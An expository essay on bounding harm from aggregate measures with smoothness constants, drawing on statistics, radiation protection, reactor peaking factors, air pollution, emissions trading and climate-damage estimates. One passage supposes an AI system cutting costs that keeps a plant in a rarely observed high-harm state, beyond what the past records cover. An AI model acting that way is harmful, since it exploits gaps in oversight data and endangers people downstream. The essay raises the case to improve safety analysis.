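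A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the values at nearby points are correlated. If the unknown function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process, one can calculate an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant that holds with a chosen probability. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls this possible but not easy. With the commonly used kernel in its experiments, the constant is proportional to the typical size of the function's variation divided by the distance over which values stay correlated. For a given size of variation, choosing that distance therefore sets the constant. The paper found only marginal gains from using a Lipschitz constant to bound the function in regions its method does not already cover, and recommends against doing so.

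*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a guarantee that needs only (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) samples, regardless of the number of variables. With ε and δ both at 0.001, that is about 6,900. The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that less than a fraction ε of pairs drawn in the same way will have slopes above the estimate. It does not limit how much steeper those pairs can be. The paper infers that the estimate is close to the true constant, but this does not follow, because a spike that occupies a small enough share of the range can have any height without violating the guarantee.

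### Fixing the smoothness in advance

Economists have the same problem when they measure the effects of policies. A regression discontinuity design compares people or places just above and just below a cutoff that determines who receives a treatment. The estimated effect is the jump in outcomes at the cutoff. But an outcome curve that bends sharply near the cutoff can look as if it jumps there. A confidence interval is called honest if it contains the true effect with at least the stated probability for every curve in the admissible class.

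Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, build honest intervals from a bound M on the curve's second derivative, and the analyst must specify M. Earlier proofs by Low and by Cai and Low imply that no method can avoid this choice. An interval that estimates M from the data cannot keep its coverage over the whole class of curves, and a method that seems to need no M relies on an implicit one.

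Their intervals are wider because they allow for the largest bias that M permits. If the analyst chooses the window around the cutoff to minimise the worst-case mean squared error, that bias is half a standard error, and a 95 per cent interval extends 2.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. The usual interval would cover the true value 92.1 per cent of the time in the worst case. If the window were 50 per cent wider, its worst-case coverage would fall to 71.9 per cent.

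Assuming too small an M can make intervals miss the truth much more often. In one simulation where the true limit was 6, intervals that assumed M = 6 contained the truth in 94.7 per cent of samples, and intervals that assumed M = 2 did so in 75.2 per cent. Intervals from the default method in a widely used software package, which chooses its windows from the data, contained the truth in 0.1 per cent of samples.

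If a dataset records age only in whole years, a larger sample will not show how average wages change between 39 and 40. Many economists handle such gaps by clustering, which treats everyone of the same age as one unit when calculating standard errors. Kolesár and Rothe (2017), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, tested this method on the wages of 170,693 American men. They pretended that turning 40 was a treatment, so the true effect was zero. With narrow and moderate age windows around 40, the nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained zero in as few as 58 per cent of samples. Clustering treats the misfit of the fitted curve as random noise, but the misfit is a fixed bias that recurs in every sample.

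Kolesár and Rothe recommend two honest alternatives. One uses a stated limit on the second derivative. The other assumes that the fitted curve's error at the cutoff is no larger than its largest error at the observed ages on the same side. Under this assumption, the data determine the size of the bias, but they cannot confirm the assumption itself.

Honest confidence intervals also make small effects hard to detect. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) shows that if the bias can be as large as B in either direction, no honest test is guaranteed to detect an effect smaller than 2B. Suppose B = 1, there is no sampling noise and the true effect is 1.9. A bias of −1 gives an estimate of 0.9, and the honest interval, from −0.1 to 1.9, still includes zero. More data do not help unless they also justify a smaller B. Freeman recommends reporting 2B next to every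 honest interval. A safety team could do the same, since a monitoring system with that bias limit might miss an increase in harm of almost 2B.

### Head Start and child mortality

In 1965 the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money from Head Start, a new programme for young children. Ludwig and Miller (2007) compared counties on either side of the poverty cutoff and found that this help greatly reduced child deaths from causes that Head Start's health services addressed. They used windows of 9, 18 and 36 percentage points of poverty around the cutoff.

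Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed 3,103 counties. They calculated the value of M for which each of the original windows would be best, and added a fourth value from a rule of thumb. In the table, effects are in deaths per 100,000, and the second column gives the largest departure from a straight line that M allows over 10 percentage points of poverty. For comparison, the average death rate in counties without assistance was 2.15.

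| Assumed M | Allowed departure from a straight line | Estimated effect | Honest 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | 0.07 | −1.11 | −2.22 to −0.01 |
| 0.0074 | 0.37 | −1.20 | −2.72 to 0.32 |
| 0.040 | 2.0 | −1.90 | −4.14 to 0.35 |
| 0.299 | 15 | −3.17 | −6.35 to 0.01 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and it requires the relationship between poverty and mortality to be almost perfectly straight. The rule of thumb allows too much curvature if a departure of 15 deaths per 100,000 is implausible. It fits a fourth-degree polynomial to each side of the cutoff and takes the largest second derivative. This is valid only if the true curve bends no more sharply over short distances than the polynomial does over long ones, which assumes there are no spikes.

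M rises by a factor of 214 from the first row to the last, but the interval becomes only 2.9 times as wide. In theory the width grows with the fifth root of M, because a larger M leads the analyst to use a narrower window, where bending matters less. The safety bound h₀ + Lδ is more sensitive to its constant, because making L 214 times as large also makes the allowance Lδ 214 times as large, unless the operator can also reduce δ.

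The estimate also changes with the window, so a larger M does not always weaken the conclusion. When Armstrong and Kolesár gave more weight to the counties nearest the cutoff, the interval excluded zero at the smallest and the largest M but not at the two values between them. An analyst who chose M after seeing these results could therefore report an interval that excludes zero or one that includes it.

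### Policies that nobody has tried

An operator who wants to replace one policy with another often has records only from the old one. If the old policy never took an action in some situation, the records contain no outcomes for that combination. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) bounds the new policy's value by assuming that the expected outcome of an action has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the characteristics of the person or situation.

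For cases that the records cover, reweighting gives an estimate of the outcome in the usual way. For every other case, the outcome is bounded using the case's distance to each recorded case. It cannot be lower than a recorded case's predicted outcome minus the Lipschitz constant L times the distance, so the highest of these values is the lower limit. Similarly, the upper limit is the lowest value of a recorded case's predicted outcome plus L times the distance. For example, if the nearest recorded user of a website has a 5 per cent chance of clicking on an article and is 0.1 away, L = 0.5 allows the unrecorded user any chance between 0 and 10 per cent. Averaging the estimates and limits over all cases gives bounds on the policy's value. With enough data, these bounds converge to the tightest that the Lipschitz assumption permits.

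Khan and colleagues tested the method on one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site showed articles at random. They simulated a more selective policy by discarding some visits, which left 10,086. Under that policy, users who scored 0.5 or less on one characteristic saw only articles that seemed likely to do well. They then evaluated policies with lower thresholds, which would show the full range of articles to some users who had never seen it.

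| Threshold of the new policy | Observations without comparable records | Reduction in interval width at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

The reduction is relative to bounds that assume only that click rates lie between 0 and 1. It is largest for thresholds near 0.5, where the new cases are close to recorded ones. As L increases, the intervals widen towards the bounds that don't assume smoothness. Compared with the original random experiment, a fitted model with no allowance for error overestimated the new policies' click rates. The intervals for the larger values of L consistently overlapped the experiment's 95 per cent interval.

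A second test, on 1,299 records from a standard yeast dataset, shows that a small sample may not reveal that a constant is too small. Khan and colleagues drew samples of different sizes and checked whether the fitted outcome model was ever steeper than L, in which case the bounds do not exist. For L = 2, the model passed in practically every sample of 4,000 records but in only 10.6 per cent of samples of 10,000, so an analyst with 4,000 records would have had no reason to doubt that constant. For L = 5, the model always passed and the bounds contained the true value in 98.4 per cent of the largest samples. But L = 5 is a weak assumption, because it places no limit on how much the outcomes of two cases can differ when the cases are 0.2 apart in a single characteristic.

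Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what the new policy must achieve and then finding how smooth the outcome has to be to guarantee it, instead of committing to one value of L. If a site will adopt the policy with a threshold of 0.3 only if at least 4.5 per cent of users click, the data guarantee that rate as long as L is at most 0.5. With L = 0.5, two users who differ by 0.2 in one characteristic can differ by up to 10 percentage points in their chance of clicking, which is more than twice the required rate. This allows considerable variation, although a small group with very different tastes could still violate the bound.

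### The largest constant that still supports the conclusion

A safety case can use the same approach. If harm must not exceed H, the bound h₀ + Lδ ≤ H holds for every constant up to

L_max = (H − h₀)/δ.

For the lake, the limit on harm is 1 microgram per swim and the reference is clean water. If the mean concentration can be as high as 10 micrograms per litre, L_max is 0.1. Since a swimmer swallows 0.03 litres, this means the concentration at the outfall must never exceed 3.3 times the mean. Someone who knows the lake's currents can judge that ratio much more easily than an abstract constant. Reducing the permitted mean to 1 microgram per litre raises the ratio to 33, so a tighter limit on the mean can make up for knowing less about the constant.

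This kind of sensitivity analysis works best when a larger constant always gives a wider interval, as in Khan and colleagues' method. The conclusion then holds up to some threshold and fails for every larger constant. The Head Start intervals do not always widen as the constant grows, so an analyst should report the whole range of results rather than one threshold.

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an example in which reporting only a threshold for an assumed parameter could mislead. Hospitals use repeated risk scores to decide when to alert staff, and an early alert can change a patient's later scores. In the hypothetical example, alerts reduce the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points, but a standard analysis shows an increase of 1 point. The parameter γ limits how much early alerts have changed the mix of patients at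 the alert threshold. Assuming γ is below 0.05, Hait's bound wrongly implies that alerts increase the risk. The true value of γ is 0.5, at which the bound runs from a 9-point reduction to an 11-point increase. A reader who saw only the 0.05 would still need to know whether γ could plausibly be that small.

Hait's procedure for finite samples also requires setting limits in advance on how fast the relevant curves can change near the alert threshold. A single 95 per cent guarantee then covers the intervals for every γ at or above the true value at once, so readers can choose γ after seeing the results, as long as it is not below the true value. Estimating the limits from the same data loses this guarantee unless a further argument justifies doing so.

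### Ordinary records and unusual states

Records from normal operation mostly cover the states that operators preferred. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate their assumption about the data region with the function 1.5 sin(q), which is steepest at q = 0. If the records cover only values of q between 1 and 2, the steepest slope in them is about 0.81 however many records there are, while the true constant is 1.5.

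*Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, and develops a theory of learning that uses an average slope instead. Using an average is sensible for prediction when future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, because rare steep regions then add little to the average error.

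An optimising system changes how often each state occurs, so an average slope taken from past records can be misleading. Suppose harm changes by 1 per unit of the aggregate in 99.9 per cent of recorded states and by 1,000 per unit in the rest, which gives an average slope of about 2. If an AI system trying to cut costs finds that the plant is cheapest to run in the steep region, it may keep the plant there all the time. A drift of 0.1 in the aggregate can then change the harm by 100, compared with the 0.2 calculated from the average slope.

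Guarantees about the frequency of violations fail for the same reason. If fewer than one pair in a thousand was too steep under the old operators, and the new system visits those pairs a thousand times as often, nearly every pair it encounters could be too steep. The old frequencies provide no information about states that the old operators never entered.

Engineers can respond by deliberately testing unusual states or by keeping the system within the region that the records cover. The second option makes that region the admissible class, but the analyst still needs an assumption such as a curvature limit to rule out spikes within it. If the system can leave that region, the uncertainty grows with L times the distance from the nearest record, and L becomes harder to defend. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may be much less smooth where there are no records, so the true constant may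 be far larger than any slope in the data.

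## Constants for physical harms: radiation, reactors and air pollution

Radiation protection has an official constant for converting a group's total radiation dose into harm. This total, called the collective dose, is the sum of the doses everyone in the group receives, measured in person-sieverts. (A sievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches.) The constant comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most national radiation rules.

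ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) assumes that at low doses each extra unit of dose adds the same amount to the risk of cancer and heritable disease. This is the linear no-threshold model, so called because it has no dose below which the risk is zero. If each person's risk is k times their dose, the expected harm in a group is

k · d₁ + k · d₂ + … = k · (d₁ + d₂ + …) = k · S,

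where S is the collective dose. Under this model, the way people share the dose makes no difference. Harm is the same throughout each cell, the residual is zero, and k is the Lipschitz constant.

For a whole population, ICRP puts k at 5.7 × 10⁻² per sievert, of which 5.5 × 10⁻² is for cancer and the rest for heritable disease. Here k measures "detriment", meaning cases weighted by how often they kill and how much they reduce quality of life, so it is not a forecast of deaths. For adult workers the coefficient is 4.2 × 10⁻².

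### One total, three outcomes

Suppose three groups each receive 1,000 person-sieverts of gamma rays in a single brief exposure. The coefficient gives a detriment of 1,000 × 0.057 = 57 for each group.

| People | Dose to each person | Detriment from the coefficient | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 mSv | 57 | An effect too small to detect, if there is one |
| 10,000 | 100 mSv | 57 | A small excess of cancers over several decades |
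| 100 | 10 Sv | 57 | Death within weeks for nearly everyone |

The 100 people suffer a different kind of injury, because very high doses kill so many cells that organs fail. ICRP calls this a tissue reaction. For gamma rays over the whole body, one sievert corresponds to about one gray, the unit of absorbed dose. According to ICRP, about half of healthy adults die within 60 days at 4 grays and about 90 per cent at 5 to 7 grays, though medical care improves survival. At 10 grays, most of the group would die before they could develop the cancers that the coefficient covers.

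A limit on collective dose therefore also requires a limit on individual dose. ICRP applies the linear assumption below about 100 millisieverts and judges that no tissue suffers clinically relevant loss of function up to about 100 milligrays. If nobody can receive more than 100 millisieverts, a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts must be spread over at least 10,000 people, which excludes the case of the 100 deaths. The individual limit defines the admissible class over which 0.057 can serve as the constant.

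Even within that class, 0.057 is a central estimate, and a safety bound needs an upper limit. ICRP relies heavily on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their doses in an instant. It halves the estimated cancer risk because experiments suggest that radiation does less damage per unit of dose when the dose is small or arrives slowly. ICRP describes the factor of 2 as a broad judgement. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 from a range of 1.1 to 2.3, and using 1.5 would raise the estimated cancer risk by a third. The coefficient also averages over age and sex, and risk differs significantly with both. An analyst who wants an upper limit for a group of children, for example, would have to choose a larger constant and justify it.

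### The warning about trivial doses

ICRP says that using the coefficient to compute cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations "is not reasonable and should be avoided". It intended collective dose for comparing protective measures, mainly in workplaces, and says that a projected number of deaths does not reflect the large biological and statistical uncertainties.

To prevent misuse of collective dose, ICRP recommends dividing the exposed population into bands of individual dose, each spanning at most two or three orders of magnitude, and reporting the number of people and the mean dose in each. This restores some of the detail lost in the total. ICRP also advises assessors to note that the most likely number of extra cases is zero when the collective dose is below the reciprocal of the coefficient k. For k = 0.057, this is about 17.5 person-sieverts, where the expected detriment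 is 1.

The warning applies more to predictions than to upper bounds. If the true risk at 1 millisievert lies below the straight line, 57 is a poor prediction for the million people but still a valid upper bound. The bound fails only if low doses are more harmful per unit than the line implies.

### The dispute over linearity

Among the bomb survivors, the risk of solid cancer is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. In a 2026 review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers. Among a million people that is 200,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of 400, so an extra 57 would be undetectable. Even among 10,000 people, where the expected number is 2,000 with a standard deviation of 40, an extra 57 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

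Supporters of the linear model therefore also rely on biology. A single track of radiation can cause DNA damage that cells repair badly. NRC staff argued in a 2012 paper that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track could do no harm. Studies of nuclear workers, who receive their doses slowly, add direct evidence. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, followed about 310,000 workers and found that deaths from solid cancer rose by about 52 per cent per gray. When they included only cumulative doses up to 100 milligrays, the estimated slope roughly doubled, although its uncertainty also grew. If that steeper slope is real, the straight line underestimates the risk at small doses.

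Opponents point to DNA repair and to adaptive responses, in which a small dose seems to prepare cells to withstand a larger one. The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold. In his May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC, President Trump said the current model lacks a "sound scientific basis", as quoted by AIP. The NRC grants that repair and adaptive responses complicate a simple extrapolation, and that the margin of error at very low doses includes zero effect. But it cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer is no higher than 10 millisieverts, compared with an annual limit of 50 for American workers.

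Another objection is that accumulated dose is the wrong aggregate. Hargraves, in *Strength of Association*, a blog post that advocates looser limits, argues that the dose rate matters and the accumulated dose hardly does, as long as nobody receives more than about 20 millisieverts a day. If that were right, one sievert in an afternoon and one sievert over fifty years would be in the same cell but cause very different harms, and no constant on accumulated dose could bound the difference. ICRP already accepts a milder version of this point by using a factor of 2. The evidence for the strong version is mostly that studies have not detected an excess, but a study of low doses could easily miss one, as the arithmetic above shows.

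### The NRC's proposal of July 2026

The executive order directed the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the principle based on it, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses as far below the legal limits as is reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the linear model, which it called the most appropriate available, and to delete ALARA from its regulations. It considered fixed limits below which a dose would count as safe, but concluded that scientific evidence does not support such a limit for cancer.

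Licensees would follow a "graded approach" in place of ALARA, adding protective measures as doses pass a series of thresholds on the way to the limit. The NRC argues that "reasonable" has no clear stopping point. It found that companies differ widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend well above its own benchmark. It expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, and says existing radiation programmes would already comply.

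The NRC's proposal would keep the basic dose limits, but it would let workers exceed some annual limits under a multi-year cap and let licensees apply for higher public limits case by case. It would also raise the dose limits for effluents, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the NRC's endorsement of the linear model but objected to the rest of the proposed rule. He said the rule would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh responded to such concerns by saying that the commission is removing ambiguity, not lowering its standards (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate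 a longstanding radiation*, 2026).

Under the linear model, a dose limit caps the risk to the most exposed person, whereas ALARA reduces the total risk. Suppose 10,000 workers average 1 millisievert a year. Their annual collective dose is 10 person-sieverts, and the expected detriment is 0.42. If the average rose to 20 millisieverts, every worker could still be within the annual limit of 50, but the expected detriment would be 8.4 for each year of exposure. The NRC does not expect such a rise at existing plants. But under the model it has kept, every millisievert below the limit adds some expected harm, so dropping ALARA can be justified only by the expense of avoiding those doses, not by a claim that they are harmless.

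The rule is not yet final. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026, and officials said in March that they would meet it, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). Public comments closed on 31 August. In July the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed the final rule for 31 December, but its September update, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), moved the date to 17 February 2027. ALARA still binds the NRC's licensees until the rule is final. The Energy Department, which sets its own rules, has already stopped using it.

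### Reactors: a constant made by design

A reactor operator can easily measure a core's total power, but the danger comes from the hottest piece of fuel. If a pipe breaks and the core loses cooling water, the fuel that was producing the most heat usually overheats first. American regulations require plants to show that in such an accident the metal cladding around the fuel would stay below 1,204 °C (2,200 °F). To show this, engineers need a limit on how much heat any short length of fuel rod produces before the accident.

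They get it from the peaking factor, F, the ratio of the highest heat output per metre of rod to the average over the core:

highest local output = F × average output.

If F has a proven upper limit, that limit is the constant for a bound on the hottest fuel.

A large pressurised-water reactor of a common American type produces 3,411 megawatts of heat in 193 fuel assemblies, each with 264 rods about 3.66 metres long. About 97.4 per cent of the heat arises in the fuel. Dividing that share by the total rod length of about 186 kilometres gives an average of 17.8 kilowatts per metre. With F at 2.32, the hottest spot produces at most 41.4 kilowatts per metre.

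In a bare, uniform cylinder of fuel, neutrons leak out at the edges, so power is highest in the middle. Along the axis, power follows the central arch of a cosine, whose average is 2/π of its peak, so the axial factor is π/2, or 1.57. From the centre outwards, power follows a Bessel function, whose peak is about 2.3 times its average over the cross-section. Multiplying the axial and radial factors gives an overall peaking factor of about 3.6.

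Designers flatten this shape by choosing where to place fresh and partly used fuel, adding neutron absorbers where the power would otherwise be too high, and surrounding the core with water that reflects neutrons back in. For each new fuel load, engineers use codes that solve the neutron equations to compute the power in every assembly over the whole operating cycle, and then reconstruct the power of individual rods.

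The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications: Westinghouse Plants* (2012), a template for operating licences, gives 2.32 as a typical limit on F at full power. The design documents for the newer AP1000 reactor use 2.60, which allows a peak of about 49 kilowatts per metre when the average is 18.8. A related factor, the ratio of the most powerful rod's total output to the average rod's, is usually limited to around 1.6. Without any knowledge of the power distribution, the only ceiling would be the average multiplied by the number of rods, about 51,000.

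Operators also check the factor while the reactor is running. In many plants they move small detectors through tubes inside the core to map the power. The template requires a measurement after each refuelling, before power exceeds 75 per cent, and then at least once every 31 days of full-power operation. The operator adds 3 per cent to the measured factor for manufacturing tolerances and 5 per cent for measurement error, so a reading of 2.10 counts as 2.27. Between maps, detectors outside the core monitor the power continuously and warn if it shifts towards the top, the bottom or one side.

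If the factor is too high, the operator can compensate by lowering the aggregate. The template requires a power reduction of at least 1 per cent for every 1 per cent by which F exceeds its limit. If F is 2.50 and the limit is 2.32, the operator must cut power by at least about 7.8 per cent. The local output then falls to 2.50 × 0.922, or 2.31 times the full-power average, which is just inside the original bound.

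The factor is valid only for the core configurations that the analysis covers. A control rod that drops or sticks changes how power is distributed in the core, so the licence restricts rod positions and separate analyses cover rod accidents. The Chernobyl disaster shows that, outside the analysed states, a reactor can be dangerous at low total power because of the position of its rods. Before the explosion in 1986, the reactor was running at about 200 megawatts of heat, roughly 6 per cent of its rated power, but the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the shutdown button, graphite sections on the rods displaced water low in the core and at first increased the reaction there.

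### Fine particles: a slope that changes

The air-pollution equivalent of the radiation coefficient is the slope of an exposure–response curve, which relates long-term exposure to the risk of death. Epidemiologists estimate the curve for fine particles (PM2.5, at most 2.5 micrometres across) by following large groups of people who live in places with different pollution levels.

Burnett, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Global estimates of mortality associated with long-term exposure to outdoor fine particulate matter*, combined 41 such groups from 16 countries. Let z be the concentration above 2.4 micrograms per cubic metre, the lowest level in their data. Their curve for deaths from non-communicable diseases and lower respiratory infections has the form

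relative risk = exp[0.143 · ln(1 + z/1.6) / (1 + e^(−(z − 15.5)/36.8))].

The table gives the risk relative to air at 2.4 micrograms and the average slope over each interval, both calculated from this formula.

| PM2.5, micrograms per cubic metre | Relative risk | Average rise per microgram since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.00 | – |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.008 |
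| 40 | 1.34 | 0.007 |
| 80 | 1.60 | 0.006 |

The curve is steepest in the cleanest air, just above 2.4 micrograms, and its slope there, about 0.035, is its Lipschitz constant. Applying that constant to a city at 80 micrograms would overstate the effect of a small change about sixfold. Applying a slope measured in a polluted city to a clean valley would be worse for safety, because it would understate the harm from a new source.

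American data also suggest a steeper slope at low levels. In *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (2017), Di, Wang and colleagues followed about 61 million older Americans and found each extra 10 micrograms was associated with a 7.3 per cent rise in mortality. Among people exposed to less than 12 micrograms, the rise was 13.6 per cent. Both studies are observational, so differences between places in income, smoking or health could distort the slope, particularly at low levels, where the effects are small.

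Above 2.4 micrograms, risk rises less steeply as exposure increases, so uneven exposure lowers the average risk for a given mean, as with any harm that levels off. If a town's mean is 20 micrograms and nobody is below 2.4, its average relative risk therefore cannot exceed 1.20. Someone beside a busy road can still have a higher relative risk.

Calculating deaths from relative risk requires the underlying death rate, which varies with age and health. At an average slope of 0.008, one extra microgram causes about 8 deaths a year per 100,000 people where the underlying rate is 1,000 per 100,000, and about 16 where it is 2,000. The town-wide bound on relative risk therefore gives a bound on deaths only if the older or sicker districts do not also have dirtier air, or if the analyst uses the highest underlying rate.

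The slope may also depend on what the particles are made of. PM2.5 measures total mass, and a microgram may consist of soot, sulphates, metals or dust. *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023) estimated that particles from coal plants carried 2.1 times the mortality risk of the same mass of PM2.5 from all sources. But EPA's 2019 review of the science found no component or source that was consistently more strongly linked to health effects than total mass. If the coal estimate is right, two cities with the same PM2.5 could suffer different harm. A regulator could apply the coal slope everywhere, which would overstate the harm from other particles, or measure coal particles separately.

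### Local exposure under a regional cap

Emissions trading adds another step between the aggregate and the harm. A regulator caps total emissions in a region and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. Trading lowers costs because the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply cut the most. But the cap does not determine where the remaining pollution comes from.

Over a range where the exposure–response curve is nearly straight, the harm is approximately

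m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + …,

where eᵢ is the emissions of plant i and mᵢ is the harm per tonne from that plant, which depends on winds, chemistry and the number of people downwind. If total emissions cannot exceed E, the harm cannot exceed E times the largest mᵢ.

Suppose a permit scheme caps the combined emissions of two plants at 1,000 tonnes a year. The plant upwind of a city causes 0.05 deaths per tonne, and the one in a desert causes 0.005. If they emit equally, 27.5 people die each year. If the city plant buys all the permits, 50 people die, which is the upper bound under the cap. If the city plant physically cannot emit more than 600 tonnes a year, the bound falls to 0.05 × 600 + 0.005 × 400 = 32 deaths.

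The US Acid Rain Program capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let them trade permits. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, compared actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which each plant used only its own permits. They found that trading had shifted emissions from western plants with few people downwind to eastern plants with many. They estimated that this shift increased health damage by more than $2 billion in one year, while trading saved about $200 million in compliance costs compared with a uniform standard. The programme as a whole, including the cap, still greatly reduced sulphur pollution.

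Studies in California have been more reassuring. In 1994 the Los Angeles region began a trading programme called RECLAIM for nitrogen oxides, which form smog and fine particles. Because winds carry pollution inland, the rules limited the use of inland permits at coastal plants. In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2012) matched RECLAIM plants with similar Californian plants under conventional regulation. Emissions fell about 20 per cent more on average at the RECLAIM plants, and they found no significant evidence that the change depended on the neighbourhood's income or ethnic make-up. However, they measured emissions near homes, which can differ from what residents breathe when the wind carries pollution elsewhere.

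California's carbon market, which began in 2013, raises a related problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but the plants that emit it also release particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm people nearby. *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity* (Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues, 2018) found that 52 per cent of regulated facilities had higher average greenhouse-gas emissions after trading began, and that neighbourhoods near facilities with increases tended to be more disadvantaged. A before-and-after comparison could not show how much of this the market caused, since the economy was also recovering.

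Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2023), in *Do environmental markets cause environmental injustice?*, addressed both weaknesses. They estimated the market's effect by comparing regulated plants with unregulated ones, then used a model of atmospheric transport to trace each plant's pollution to where it arrived. The gap in exposure between disadvantaged and other communities had been widening before 2013, and they found that the market narrowed it. This is stronger evidence about exposure than a count of nearby emissions. But the gap is a difference between group averages, so one neighbourhood could become much more polluted while the gap shrank. The result also covers only the trades companies made under past prices, whereas a bound would have to cover every trade the cap permits.

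A regulator who knows each plant's harm per tonne can avoid this difficulty by weighting the permits accordingly. In the two-plant example, the city plant would surrender ten times as many permits per tonne as the desert plant, and the cap would limit deaths directly wherever the emissions occurred. The weights would be only as accurate as the measurements of how pollution travels, and the regulator would have to revise them when people moved or new plants changed the chemistry of the air.

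The four sources of knowledge in these cases also fail in different ways. In radiation protection, linearity lets total dose stand in for harm, but it remains an assumption at the doses most people receive. In a reactor, controlled geometry keeps the peaking factor small and monitoring detects when it drifts, but only while the core stays within the analysed states. Outdoors, nobody controls where people live or how the wind blows, so a bound has to rely on measured transport instead of geometry, and the slope of the health response still varies with the level and perhaps the make-up of the pollution.

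## Constants for economic and social harms: climate damage and bank failures

Economists summarise climate damage as the share of world output lost per degree of warming, a coefficient much like the one for radiation. The aggregate is the Earth's mean surface temperature. The harm is the shortfall in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, compared with a world that had not warmed. With a reliable coefficient, a government could turn a limit on warming into a limit on lost output, but published values range from about 1 per cent per degree to more than 30 per cent.

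### Output lost per degree

Most earlier estimates put the loss at 1 to 3 per cent. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024; revised version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) puts it at over 20 per cent. The paper uses two datasets, one covering 43 countries from 1860 to 2019 and the other 173 countries from 1960 to 2019.

Temperature and output have both risen for a century, so a simple comparison would show a relationship even if neither affected the other. Bilal and Känzig therefore studied short departures from the trend. They predicted each year's global temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier, and treated the prediction error as a "temperature shock". Volcanic eruptions, the solar cycle and El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, all contribute to such shocks. For each horizon h from 0 to 10 years, they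 then fitted

change in log GDP per person from year t − 1 to year t + h = α_h + θ_h · shock_t + controls + error.

Here θ_h is the effect of a 1 °C shock after h years, and the controls include past growth and global recessions.

The GDP loss per degree of warming depends on how long the warming lasts, so any quoted figure should state the duration. After a temporary 1 °C shock, world GDP per person falls by 2 to 3 per cent in the first year and by 12 to 16 per cent after six years, while the warming fades to about half a degree. To estimate the effect of a permanent degree, Bilal and Känzig divide the accumulated loss of output by the accumulated warming. For example, if output averaged 10 per cent below trend while the temperature averaged half a degree above it, the permanent loss would be 20 per cent. Their actual estimates are 20 per cent in the shorter dataset and 29 in the longer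 one, or 22 and 34 when they use country-level data instead of world totals. A draft from November 2024 gave a headline figure of 12 per cent, close to the later version's peak effect for a temporary shock.

Typical temperature shocks in the data are 0.1 to 0.2 degrees, and the largest are near 0.3. Bilal and Känzig found similar effects per degree for smaller and larger shocks, but that supports a linear relationship only within this range.

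### Why the choice of temperature changed the constant

Bilal and Känzig also applied their method to each country's own temperature. The estimated permanent loss fell to 3 per cent per degree, which they could not distinguish statistically from zero. The economies and the method were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of aggregate variable.

Suppose every country loses 3 per cent of its output per degree of its own warming and another 17 per cent per degree of global warming, because warmer oceans bring storms and droughts everywhere. If the whole world warms by one degree, each country loses 20 per cent. An economist then compares two countries in the same year, one of which warmed by half a degree more than the other. The country that warmed more loses an extra 1.5 per cent, which gives a slope of 3 per cent per degree. The comparison doesn't capture the effect of global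 warming because that effect is the same in both countries.

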